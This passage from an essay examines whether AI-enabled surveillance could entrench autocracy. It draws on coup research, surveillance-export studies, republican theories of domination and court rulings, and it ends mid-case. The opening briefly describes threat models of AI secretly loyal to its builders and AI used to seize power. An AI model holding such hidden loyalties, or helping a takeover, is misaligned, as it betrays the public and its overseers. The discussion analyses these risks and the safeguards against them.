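AI could weaken this check. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, describes three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader. People who build AI could make it secretly loyal to themselves, and it would stay loyal to them after an army or ministry adopted it. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. The report recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several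 independent bodies access to the best ones.

In a later interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar argues that a leader may not need a coup to seize power. Societies developed checks and balances over centuries to restrain people working at human speed, and a leader with a vast AI workforce might bypass them. The result would be extreme *power concentration*, in which a small group controls a state or society and others can no longer check its power.

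These arguments concern AI that can do most of a government's work, and there is little direct evidence for them yet. The most relevant finding in *AI-tocracy* is that Chinese police departments that bought face recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is a small step towards needing fewer people, and it reduced the need for patrol officers before the need for office staff. But *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes a government that has combined digital technology with grassroots organisations, so even a leading user of surveillance technology still relies on people in each neighbourhood.

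Automation may also shift a ruler's need for cooperation to different people instead of ending it. A ruler who replaces 100,000 police officers with software still depends on the engineers who maintain it and the companies that supply its chips. They could refuse too, but there would be far fewer of them, so a ruler could more easily watch or bribe them all.

### Can surveillance turn a democracy into an autocracy?

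The evidence so far comes from countries that were already dictatorships. There is less evidence on whether surveillance helps to destroy democracies.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI, mostly face recognition, from 2008 to 2021. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The paper compares mature democracies with a combined group of autocracies and weak democracies, using a standard score of how democratic a country's institutions are.

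When unrest was one standard deviation higher, an autocracy or weak democracy was about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China that year. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did purchases from the United States. The researchers also used an index of election quality, which covers factors such as whether the opposition could run and whether the media were biased. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, elections got worse between the mid-2000s and about 2020 in those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Elections showed no clear decline among 45 mature democracies.

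The researchers suggest that buying the technology and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten control, and they don't claim that one caused the other. They point out that the same kinds of regime also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest. Elections also worsened where such governments bought surveillance AI from American companies during unrest, although that estimate is less precise.

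In another of their comparisons, one of the 21 countries in the combined group that imported an above-median amount of surveillance AI during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. With so few countries, a gap at least this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five if imports made no difference.

The study therefore suggests that surveillance AI accompanies a turn towards harsher rule where institutions are already weak. It doesn't show how often surveillance AI has caused a working democracy to collapse, partly because it groups weak democracies with autocracies. Sania and colleagues found that systems under executive control in security and military institutions often escape formal oversight, and that it is hard to hold anyone responsible for fragmented systems, which many agencies and companies share. A would-be autocrat could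 exploit these weaknesses, but the researchers' study compares surveillance systems and doesn't measure whether the countries using them became less democratic.

In 2019, state agencies in Poland, a democracy, used Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, against Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the opposition's parliamentary election campaign. State television broadcast doctored versions of messages from his phone. The governing party won that election, but it lost its majority at the next one, in 2023, and left office. Spying on the opposition gave the party an unfair advantage, but voters could still remove it.

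In the two studies by Beraja and colleagues, Chinese police signed contracts for face recognition within a quarter after local unrest, and foreign governments did so within the same year. A determined government can therefore order this technology quickly, which reduces the added harm if a hostile government inherits the equipment, but not if it inherits old recordings.

### Could such a government last for ever?

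Some writers fear that a government with enough surveillance could become permanent. The economist Bryan Caplan made an early version of this case in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China weakened after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were less committed to it and could see that freer countries were richer. Caplan argued that technology could prevent this loss of commitment by prolonging leaders' lives or screening out disloyal successors, and that a world government would leave no freer country to compare with. Caplan's personal guess was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. Even a much smaller chance would matter if such a government really were permanent.

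MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect the danger much sooner. They think AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Institutions would then have far less time than usual to make decisions that are hard to reverse. The dangers they list include AI-enabled autocracy and a "human takeover" by whoever controls AI far more capable than people. They propose, among other things, spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries before anyone can seize control.

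Even if surveillance makes repression effective, it doesn't follow that the regime will be permanent. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class AI surveillance that lets a government control hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophe from which humanity could generally recover. They put a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove in the same category as human extinction.

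Past dictatorships have fallen when their elites split, their economies failed or they lost wars. Surveillance of officials could prevent some splits, but it gives great power to the officials who carry it out. A secret police chief who knows everyone's secrets is well placed to replace the ruler.

Economic decline is a less reliable limit on dictatorship than the Soviet collapse suggests. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese companies produced about 49% more software, including software for ordinary customers, in the two years after their first police contract in an area with recent unrest, so repression helped to pay for innovation. But the Stasi study suggests that pervasive surveillance can leave a region poorer for decades. A dictatorship also remains exposed to war while strong rivals exist, which is why Caplan worried most about a world government.

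Surveillance can also mislead the people who rely on it. When people know that the state is listening, they say what officials want to hear, and officials pass good news upwards to protect themselves. Romania's secret police, the Securitate, were among the most feared in eastern Europe, yet on 21 December 1989 the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a mass rally in Bucharest to show public support. The crowd jeered, and the next day the army changed sides and Ceaușescu fled. AI could help rulers detect hidden opposition by tracking what people do as well as what they say, but a model that learns mostly from frightened people's messages will underestimate how many of them would join a revolt.

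A permanent regime would have to escape all of these dangers indefinitely, and no government has done so. History is weaker evidence about a government that had replaced most of its officials and soldiers with obedient machines, because every past ruler depended on people.

### What if the state enforced every rule?

Surveillance could also entrench a society's current laws and morals, even if its government changes at every election. Schneier and Penney (2026), in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, expect AI systems to notice every offence, from shoplifting to jaywalking, and to fine the offender at once. They point out that in many countries, same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were at first illegal and widely considered immoral, then many people stopped thinking them immoral, and the law changed only later. Before the law changed, a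 counterculture had to break it and show everyone else that no disaster followed. Schneier and Penney argue that social progress becomes impossible if surveillance stops people from experimenting in this way.

One of their examples may overstate how far surveillance had been automated. They describe a Chinese debtor whom cameras recognised at a Beijing junction, where a billboard displayed his name and identity number. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) cites a *New York Times* report that China's well-known billboards of jaywalkers depended on people sorting through photographs, and adds that the Chinese government routinely exaggerates its abilities. That report is old, and software could do much more of the sorting today.

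"Impossible" is too strong. People can campaign against a law without breaking it, and they can see what happens in places that don't have it. Strict enforcement might even speed up the repeal of some laws. If every marijuana smoker in a democracy were fined each time they smoked, millions of voters would have a reason to object. But strict enforcement would have done little for gay men in the 1950s, because most voters had no reason to fear the laws against them. Schneier and Penney's argument is therefore most convincing for small, unpopular groups whose members need to live unnoticed for years before others accept them.

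Fear of surveillance can also wear off. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) argue that pervasive monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely at first, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and lower their estimate of the risk of disobeying. If Schneier and Penney are right about enforcement, though, the effect may last, because people fined for every offence have no reason to lower that estimate.

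## Is an unused power to watch people already a harm?

Suppose the invented city runs its cameras for 30 years, the police search only for stolen cars, and no hostile mayor ever takes office. Republican political theorists, whose tradition dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, would say the cameras may still have made residents less free the whole time. Some social scientists suspect a more practical harm, because people who think the police could be watching may stay away from a clinic or a meeting.

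### The slave of a kindly master

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave is unfree even if a kind master lets the slave do anything. The slave can speak or travel only while the master remains willing, and the master may change her mind. Pettit compares the master to a doorkeeper who has left every door open but could shut any of them. On this view, freedom requires the absence of domination, not just the absence of interference.

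One person dominates another when they can interfere in the other's choices at will and the other has no control over that ability. Interference includes blocking an option, attaching a penalty to it or lying about it. Simpson's critique of Pettit, *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), illustrates control with a drinker who gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet and tells the friend to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If the friend then withholds the key overnight, the friend interferes but doesn't dominate, because the drinker set the terms. The friend would dominate the drinker by deciding alone to keep the key, even out of concern for the drinker's health.

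A slave therefore isn't free just because the master is kind or sincerely believes that mistreating slaves is wrong. The slave needs a restraint that the master cannot remove, such as a law that courts enforce. Under Pettit's "eyeball test," people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

### From masters to databases

Holding a list of names can amount to a power to interfere with the people on it. Roberts (2019), in the doctoral thesis *Privacy in the Republic*, gives the example of a secret database that British construction companies kept, apparently with help from the police, on 3,200 workers they considered troublemakers. Any company that consulted it could turn a worker away. Roberts argues that the people who ran and read the database held dominating power over everyone on it, because the workers had no say in whether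 it existed or how companies used it.

In another of Roberts's cases, someone reads your browsing history without your knowledge and tells a friend, and a third person overhears. None of them acts on it. Most people would agree that you have lost some privacy, but Roberts thinks liberal accounts struggle to explain the harm. Nobody has interfered with you, and you can't feel inhibited by something you don't know about. Roberts locates the harm in the power these three people now have to expose or manipulate you if they choose.

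The philosopher David Archard, in a passage that Roberts quotes, says that someone afraid to act merely because others know her secrets has a "weak personality". Roberts replies that ordinary people care a lot about privacy. In a survey for a British government committee in 1972, respondents ranked it first among seven social and civil-rights issues, above a free press. Roberts also cites psychological research suggesting that bad moods make people pay more attention to others' expectations. But this evidence concerns people who know or suspect that they have lost privacy. A victim who never finds out feels no anxiety about it, so in that case Roberts relies entirely on the claim that being in someone's power is bad in itself.

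The historian Quentin Skinner, who helped revive the republican idea, applied it to the state after the Snowden leaks, in an answer added to an interview with Richard Marshall. William Hague, then Britain's foreign secretary, had said that people who had done nothing wrong had nothing to fear. Skinner objected that free people need to know that nobody *could* interfere with them, and that officials' promises to use their power only for the common good don't give them that assurance. In an interview with the Stanford Humanities Center, he made the same reply to media companies that promise never to use people's data against them. *How to be free when the state is watching* (2025) also treats a state's likely capacity for mass surveillance as domination, whether or not the state uses it.

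Hoye and Monaghan, in *Surveillance, freedom and the republic*, agree that domination describes the problem better than interference or lost privacy does. They are more pessimistic about solving it, and argue that surveillance has outgrown the institutions republicans have traditionally relied on. To counter surveillance, they propose stronger privacy and a dedicated "antipower", Pettit's word for whatever protects people from domination.

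According to *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020), Pettit counts a capacity as domination only if it is "more or less ready to be exercised" and its holder is aware of it. An officer in the invented city who could search a year of journeys without anyone noticing has such a capacity, but a hostile mayor who has not yet won an election does not. For people who might gain power later, Pettit thinks what matters is how likely they are to gain it. The republican view therefore adds a complaint about whoever has unchecked access today, but it cannot replace forecasts about future governments.

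### Does only likely interference reduce freedom?

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that only actual or probable interference reduces freedom, and that power matters as a sign of it. They can still explain why most slaves of kindly masters are unfree. A master's mood may change, and she may withdraw her favour from a slave who stops flattering her. The slave can speak freely or stop flattering but, unlike a free person, probably can't do both. Jeremy Waldron, whom Gädeke quotes, similarly holds that what counts is "the prospect of interference, not the mere potential".

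Kramer's test case is a gentle giant who could overpower everyone nearby but wants only to forage and meditate alone. As Simpson reports, Kramer says the giant dominates the neighbours without making them any less free.

The philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a retired Soviet general who secretly kept usable nuclear missiles as a hobby during the 1990s. Gaus would have been a little less safe than he thought, but he found it absurd to say that he would have become freer when a man he had never heard of gave up the missiles.

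The general's case is a good test for surveillance because most people in a large database never meet its operators. Two republican theorists, Frank Lovett and Christopher McCammon, reply that domination occurs only between people who take account of each other when deciding what to do. That would exempt the general, but it would also seem to exempt a database so secret that nobody in it has heard of it, which is the sort of case Roberts wanted to explain. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* rejects this reply and accepts that the general makes people less free. It treats such cases as evidence that institutions have left a dangerous power unguarded.

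This is consistent, but it means many people dominate each of us. The idea therefore helps us choose between tools only if domination comes in degrees. Pettit says it does, depending on things like how easily and safely someone could interfere and which choices they could affect. An officer who can search alone, leave no record and act on the result would dominate people more than an officer who needs a judge's approval.

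The two views usually recommend the same safeguards, since a warrant rule both restrains officers and makes abuse less likely. They disagree most about trustworthy people whom no one checks. If the city had an honest police chief and no ordinance, Carter and Kramer would see little loss of freedom as long as the chief and any likely successor stayed honest, while Pettit would see a serious loss from the first day. The dispute also affects how to add up a tool's harms. If Carter and Kramer are right, a city that has already counted the expected harm of future misuse, including any flattery and caution it causes, should not add unfreedom as a separate harm, because that would count the same harm twice.

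### Could any group of people dominate you?

Simpson's objection is more damaging, because Simpson accepts Pettit's starting point and argues that it makes freedom impossible. In Simpson's example, a slave has three masters and is strong enough to resist any one of them but not two. If one master wants to attack, the slave is safe only as long as both of the others refuse to join in. If all three are kind, two of them would have to change their minds, instead of one, but the slave would still be wise to flatter them all. Simpson concludes that together they dominate the slave.

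Nearly everyone is in this slave's position. A few customers in a café could join together to throw you out, and often only their decency stops them. The police could protect you, but they could also join the rest of the public against you. If freedom requires protection that doesn't depend on other people's decency, nobody is free.

Pettit might answer that the three kind masters have no power over the slave until they agree to act. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has suggested, without endorsing it, a test that gives this result. The test is whether interference would happen if one person wanted it and everyone else's wishes stayed the same. With three kind masters it wouldn't, because the other two would still not want to interfere.

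Simpson thinks Pettit cannot give this answer, because Pettit relies on the people's ability to combine as the final check on the state. No citizen can overthrow a government alone. If people who have not yet organised already have the power to resist a tyrant, they also have the power to attack you. If they lack the power to resist, nothing controls the state, and it dominates everyone.

In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) respond that only some unorganised groups can act. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening and two of her neighbours would each like to attack her, but neither could do it alone. They can't attack together unless each knows what the other wants and they have a plan, such as a place to meet. Asking around for an accomplice is risky in a healthy society. Lovett and Pettit say the neighbours might come to dominate her, but don't do so until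 they overcome these obstacles.

They call a group a "capable team" if it already has this mutual knowledge and an obvious plan, and such a group dominates even if it never acts. Their example is a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, where every white customer knew that the others would help eject a Black visitor. They argue that citizens of a well-run democracy are a capable team for resisting an abusive government, since protesters can expect others to back them, but are not a capable team for attacking individuals at random.

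The reply works against the claim that every possible group dominates us. It is weaker in the case of the three kind masters, who could easily talk to one another. Lovett and Pettit concede that their slave may have good reason to be afraid, but they say the fear comes from the chance that the masters will become able to act together, not from an ability they already have. In such cases their view comes close to Carter and Kramer's, because the slave's danger depends on probability.

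On this account, a shared surveillance network may create capable teams. The immigration agents who asked local police to search Flock's cameras as a favour already knew whom to ask and how the search worked. Surveillance can also break up the team of citizens that is supposed to restrain the government, by making it risky for them to find out who would join a protest. Lovett and Pettit accept that popular control may fail where the authorities intimidate people.

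Kolodny doubts that domination is the right diagnosis. As Simpson describes his view, the master wrongs the slave by placing the slave beneath her in a social hierarchy, even if the slave loses no freedom. Kolodny also thinks some hierarchies are less objectionable than others, for instance because people can leave them. That would make a population register worse than a shop's loyalty card, which a customer can throw away. Pettit (2026) addresses this challenge in *Domination and Subordination* and notes that Kolodny is sympathetic to much of the republican approach.

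### When would a surveillance agency not dominate?

Republicans don't have to oppose every agency that can read people's messages. Pettit says a state can interfere with its citizens without dominating them if they share equal control over how it does so. He wants the law and entrenched rights to limit officials, and he wants citizens to have the information and courts they need to challenge those officials. He also wants voters to choose the main decision-makers and independent bodies to check the decision-makers' work. His test is whether people who lose out from a decision can reasonably blame their loss on "tough luck" and not on a hostile or indifferent ruler.

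An agency could pass this test if outsiders approved its searches, read its logs and had the power to stop it. Officials' good character would not be enough, though General Allen relied on it when he reassured senators about the NSA in 1975. The rules must also be hard for one faction to change. Pettit suggests that some parts of the constitutional framework might be amended only by referendum, perhaps with more than a simple majority. By that standard, an ordinance gives residents little protection if the city council can widen it at a single meeting.

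Secrecy is a harder problem, because people cannot challenge a search they never hear about. European judges have sometimes reasoned similarly about secret surveillance. Skinner would require the state to tell people in advance what it monitors and why, and would make the agencies answer to Parliament as well as to ministers. Skinner also says in the same interview that freedom is guaranteed only where there is no surveillance. These positions are consistent only if even a supervised agency takes away some of people's freedom, which Skinner is prepared to trade for security.

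Kolodny also objects that, even with open and well-run oversight, one voter among millions cannot direct an agency, so an equal share of control may give an individual no control at all. Pettit answers that nobody can fairly demand more than an equal share, since having more would mean dominating everyone else. This explains why equal shares are fair, but it is less clear that they make the person under surveillance free.

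### Do people hold back when someone might be watching?

*Being Free, Feeling Free* asks whether people who are afraid to go out after dusk are unfree because they feel unfree, even if an attack is unlikely. Surveillance raises a similar question when people hold back from lawful activities because they think someone may be watching. This chilling effect can occur even when nobody is watching. Researchers can measure it, but American courts have been reluctant to treat self-censorship alone as an injury.

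Snowden's leaks in June 2013 gave researchers a natural experiment. Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), counted monthly visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Visits had been rising, but they dropped by almost 30% when the news broke and then trended downward. Comparison groups of articles on other subjects did not show the same pattern.

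The timing fits a chilling effect but doesn't prove one. Interest in terrorism rises after an attack and then fades, and the Boston Marathon bombing happened less than two months before the leaks. The study also counted page visits, not individual readers, so it can't show who stayed away, why, or whether they read about the subject elsewhere.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google's data on the popularity of 282 search terms in 11 countries and had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble. After the leaks, searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. The drop was only a few per cent, much smaller than the one Penney found. Comparing risky terms with harmless ones helps to rule out a general change in how people used Google, but the data measure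 only a term's popularity relative to other searches, and other news could have affected the risky terms in particular.

Both studies measure the effect of publicity. In June 2013 the public learned what the NSA could already do. If the agency had kept its secret, there would presumably have been no drop, even though it would have had the same power over the same people. The studies are therefore evidence that surveillance changes behaviour when people know about it, but they cannot support Roberts's claim about people who never find out.

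Experiments can control what people are told, though this usually makes them less realistic. For *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff showed some of 255 participants a reminder that the NSA monitors the internet. All the participants then read an invented Facebook post about American air strikes and said how willing they would be to respond to it. The reminder mainly affected people who thought the surveillance was justified, making them less willing to speak when they believed that others disagreed with them. An effect that appears only in a combination of conditions needs a larger replication, and the study measured only whether people said they would comment, which may differ from what they would do.

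Surveys tend to find bigger effects. In one that Penney published in 2017, 62% of more than 1,200 American internet users said government surveillance would make them less likely to speak or write about certain things online, though they were predicting their behaviour in a hypothetical situation. When the writers' organisation PEN America surveyed its members in 2013, 16% said they had already avoided a topic in their writing or speech, but these were writers who chose to answer a survey on surveillance.

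By contrast, Sören Preibusch examined search and browsing data in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) and found that the leaks had little lasting effect on how people protected their privacy. His finding doesn't contradict Penney's, since someone can avoid an article about car bombs without installing new software, but it counts against the idea that the leaks changed most people's habits.

Psychologists have also tested whether a hint of being watched changes how people behave. In a well-known 2006 experiment, people paid nearly three times as much into an office honesty box for drinks when a picture of eyes hung above it. In 2017, Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined the results of many similar experiments and found no overall effect on generosity. But pictures of eyes carry no threat of arrest, so we can learn little from this result about fear of the police.

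Evidence about actual monitoring is also mixed. Informers seem to have made East Germans less trusting, but secret-police officers seem to have provoked Poles to protest. Chen and Zhan argue that Chinese citizens get used to being monitored. If so, even a real chilling effect may not last. Chilling is probably strongest when people think someone may punish them for a particular act, and weak when the watcher seems remote.

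If so, openness could also do harm. Skinner wants governments to announce what they monitor, because people can't control a power they don't know about, but an announcement could make some people more cautious. The Snowden studies can't show how much more cautious, because the news in 2013 was that surveillance went much further than most people had realised. A government that published clear limits might reassure as many people as it frightened.

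## How do courts treat surveillance that may never have happened?

Suppose a driver in the invented city asks a judge to make the police delete their year of plate readings, because a hostile mayor might one day search them. The city's lawyers will ask what harm she has suffered. The police have obeyed the ordinance and, as far as she knows, nobody has ever looked up her car. Courts usually hear only people who have suffered an injury of their own, a requirement that American judges call *standing* and the European Court of Human Rights calls *victim status*. Such an injury is hard to show when surveillance is secret, because the authorities rarely tell the people they watch. Courts in Germany, the United States and at the European level have dealt with this difficulty differently.

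### Complaining that a law exists

The European Court of Human Rights applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states and protects private life and correspondence under Article 8. In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a 1968 law that let officials open letters and tap phones, sometimes without ever telling the target. The German government told the court that it had not watched any of them.

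The judges heard the case anyway, because if they required proof of surveillance, a state could escape review by keeping its surveillance secret. They held that the law interfered with the privacy of everyone who might use the post or the telephone, because all of them lived under the threat of surveillance. They also warned that such a law could destroy democracy "on the ground of defending it", but they ruled for Germany because they thought its supervisory bodies were independent enough to prevent abuse.

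In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights settled when people can challenge secret surveillance without proving that it happened to them. Russian phone companies had to install equipment that gave the security service direct access to mobile calls, and Zakharov, the editor-in-chief of a publishing company, had no proof that anyone had listened to his. According to *Terrorism Surveillance measures*, a digest by the court's registry, the judges consider whether the law could apply to the complainant and whether the complainant has an effective remedy at home. Without an effective remedy, the threat of surveillance is itself an interference with privacy, and complainants need not show any risk that the state has watched them. If they do have an effective remedy, they must show that their personal situation puts them at potential risk. Zakharov had no effective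 remedy in Russia, and he won.

Van der Sloot (2018) argues in *A new approach to the right to privacy* that the court seems to accept the republican principle of non-domination in complex cases about data. On this reading, the judges look at who holds power and how they could abuse it, instead of looking for an interference with one person. The *Zakharov* test fits this reading well because it depends on whether anyone can hold the watchers to account. But the judges still call the threat an "interference", and they may only have been dealing with the difficulty of proving secret surveillance. If proof was their main concern, they would have less reason to hear the driver, who knows about the cameras and worries about how a different mayor might use them.

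### Bulk interception with safeguards

*Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) arose from Snowden's leaks about Britain's interception of internet traffic. The court decided a similar case against Sweden, *Centrum för rättvisa*, on the same day. There, it accepted that the mere possibility of interception was enough for a complaint, because Sweden offered only limited remedies.

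The court held that bulk interception affects privacy from the moment an agency collects the data, and affects it more as analysts search, read and keep the messages. But it allowed states to intercept in bulk if an independent body approves each operation before it starts and others supervise and review it. The law must also set out the grounds for interception, how analysts select and use material, when they may share it and when they must destroy it. Both countries lost because their rules fell short. In Britain, for example, a minister, not an independent body, had approved the warrants. Both countries could continue bulk interception once they had fixed their rules.

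Duroy and Scheinin (2026), in *National Security as Exception*, argue that the court now checks procedure and leaves governments to decide whether mass surveillance is necessary and proportionate. They found the word "proportionality" 60 times in the British judgment and 18 times in the Swedish one. In the court's own assessment, the word always described what national authorities should do, not what the judges had done. Duroy and Scheinin want the court to estimate how much security a programme provides and how much it harms privacy, then compare the two.

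Duroy and Scheinin also doubt that bulk interception finds unknown terrorists. In 2015 David Anderson, the British government's independent reviewer of terrorism law, described six cases in which it had succeeded. Duroy and Scheinin conclude that in at least four of them, and possibly all six, the agencies already had a suspicion and used the data to follow it up. Anderson's fuller review in 2016 is harder to dismiss. His team examined about 60 examples, with access to secret material, and found that the agencies had proved their case for bulk interception. But outsiders can't check that finding, and Duroy and Scheinin's main complaint is that the Strasbourg judges didn't test the evidence either.

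Their criticism is especially serious if the danger is a future government. They think the court trusts western European governments to act in good faith but shows little deference to Russia, Turkey or Hungary. General Allen asked the US Senate for similar trust in 1975 when he vouched for "the present players". A less trustworthy government could replace the independent supervisor its predecessor appointed, and it would still have the interception equipment. It could also cite the 2021 judgments as authority that bulk interception is lawful in principle, as Justice Jackson feared later officials would do with *Korematsu*.

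A republican might defend the court here, because independent approval and review are the kind of outside control that Pettit asks for. This defence works only if the controls operate in practice. The court said in a 2022 Bulgarian case that they must, but Duroy and Scheinin think it is unclear whether this requirement applies to mass surveillance in every member state.

Of the court's judgments discussed here, *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) comes closest to assessing a tool by what it could be used to do. Russian law required messaging services to store users' messages and help the security service decrypt them. Telegram said it could not help decrypt a few suspects' end-to-end encrypted chats without weakening encryption for everyone. The court reasoned that such a weakness would make general surveillance technically possible and that criminals might exploit it too. It held that the law impaired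 the essence of the right to privacy. Duroy and Scheinin take this to mean that some intrusions are impermissible whatever the security benefit, though they worry that the ruling could remain an isolated "good" judgment against a "bad" country.

### Germany's answer: judge the power by what it permits

West Germany's 1983 Census Act required people to report their name, address, religion, occupation, how they travelled to work and how long it took. Local authorities could use some of the answers to correct their population registers, and statistical offices could pass individual records, without names, to other public bodies.

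Germany's Federal Constitutional Court usually lets people challenge a law only after officials have applied it to them. It makes exceptions, for instance where a law forces people into decisions they cannot later reverse, and it heard the census complaints before officials had demanded answers from anyone. The *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which in principle lets people decide who learns and uses their personal data.

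The judges reasoned that a fact's importance depends on how it can be used and combined with other data, as well as on how private it seems. The length of a woman's bus ride to work, say 40 minutes, reveals little by itself, but together with her home address and her employer's name, it shows roughly when and where to find her. The court concluded that no personal data is trivial once computers can link records. It also feared that people who expect the state to record their attendance at a meeting will stay away, which harms democracy as well as them.

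The court allowed the census questions, including the one on religion, but required extra safeguards. It struck down the comparison with the registers and most of the transfers to other bodies, so the judgment restricted the sharing of data between authorities more than its collection. The Germans occupying the Netherlands in 1941 could easily have repealed such a restriction. A separate rule that statistical offices delete names as soon as they no longer need them would have left such occupiers less to find.

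Forty years later, the Federal Constitutional Court considered police software that links databases. Police in Hesse used one such platform, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year. It was built on Gotham, a program from the American company Palantir. Hamburg's law was nearly identical to Hesse's, but police there had never used it. The court found both laws unconstitutional, according to its summary of the judgment, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023).

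Both laws put almost no limit on which data the police could analyse or how. Officers could include people not suspected of anything, and could use self-learning AI to look for statistical anomalies. The court rejected these powers even though police in Hamburg had not used them and the technology for unlimited analysis did not yet exist. The judges held that they had to assess the intrusions that were "legally possible".

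The judgment does not ban such software. Instead, it requires stronger reasons for more intrusive analysis:

- Analysis that can produce detailed profiles is allowed only against an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty.
- If a law limits the data and methods enough to make the analysis less intrusive, the police may use it against less serious threats.
- If the software learns no more than officers could realistically have found by hand, only more slowly, it may be enough to respect the purposes for which the police collected the data.

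Hamburg's and Hesse's laws had the same defect. The court voided Hamburg's law at once, where the police had never used the power, but let Hesse's police continue using it under restrictions until the end of September 2023 at the latest, because they relied on it. This modestly supports the premise that tools are hard to remove once they are in place.

### New laws for Palantir's software

Since then, the federal and state governments have produced what Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, calls a wave of legislation. He notes that in almost three dozen earlier decisions on the security authorities' powers over information, the court had also asked for repairs instead of rejecting a method altogether. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of the limits the judges explained, such as leaving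 some databases out of the analysis.

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil-rights group behind the 2023 case, has challenged several of these laws. GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* reports that North Rhine-Westphalia rewrote its law in late 2025 and that in February 2026 the court declined to hear the group's complaint, so the state's police may still use Gotham. In Bavaria, the police used a Palantir platform for at least a year without a legal basis. Complaints against Bavaria's law and Hesse's new one were still pending in September 2026.

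Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, writes that federal proposals would extend automated analysis to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, criticises a related draft on criminal investigations for setting its thresholds too low and not requiring a judge's order.

The German test assesses what the law permits, taking into account technology that doesn't exist yet. It is less useful when the state's technology can already do more than the law permits. A state could buy software able to profile everyone and pass a narrow law that lets the police use it only to prevent murders. The court might uphold that law, and a hostile majority could widen it later. The court could strike down the wider law, but the new government would already have the software.

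To prepare for searches, police can permanently merge their records, including those of victims, witnesses and bystanders. Botta (2026) argues in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* that this merger is a serious interference even before anyone runs a search, and that the laws allowing it are unconstitutional because they don't say which records may be merged or how long they may be kept. If the court agrees, it could limit which records a later government inherits as well as how today's police may use them.

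### Why fear of surveillance rarely counts in American courts

In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists sued the US Army, which had been collecting reports on civilian protests and storing them in a computerised data bank. They said the system's existence discouraged people from speaking and meeting. The Supreme Court voted five to four not to let the case proceed. People who say surveillance has discouraged them must show "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm". The majority said it was not enough to know about the programme and fear that the Army might one day use the information against them, which is almost exactly the driver's argument.

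*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) made the rule stricter. A 2008 law allowed the government to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. Lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups who often spoke to likely targets sued on the day it took effect. The court, again divided five to four, required harm that was "certainly impending". It said the plaintiffs were relying on a chain of guesses:

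1. The government would target their contacts.
2. It would use this law and not some other power.
3. The special court that reviews such surveillance would approve.
4. The interception would succeed.
5. The plaintiffs' own conversations would be among those intercepted.

Some of the plaintiffs had flown abroad to avoid speaking by phone. The court held that they couldn't create a right to sue by spending money to avoid a harm that was not certain to happen.

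Without this rule, anyone who disliked a programme could ask unelected judges to supervise the intelligence services, which is supposed to be the job of Congress and the president. But the rule also gives the government an advantage in court when a programme is secret. Snowden's leaks began a little over three months after *Clapper*, and one leaked document was an order requiring a phone company to hand over its customers' call records in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the ACLU, a customer of that company, to sue because the order gave it evidence it would not have had before the leak. The court ruled that Congress had not authorised the programme.

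### Location records and the *Chatrie* case

American judges have been much more receptive to challenges when police obtain a defendant's data for a criminal case. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but for decades courts held that it did not cover information people had given to a company. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for months of phone-location records that the FBI had obtained without a warrant while investigating a series of robberies. The majority was troubled that such records covered everyone, not just suspects, and let police retrace the movements of someone nobody had suspected at the time.

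The Supreme Court extended this protection in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000, police obtained a *geofence warrant*, which asks a company to identify phones that were in a particular area. Google first supplied anonymous data on every phone its Location History service had recorded within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. Officers then narrowed the list in two stages and received identifying details for three people, including Okello Chatrie.

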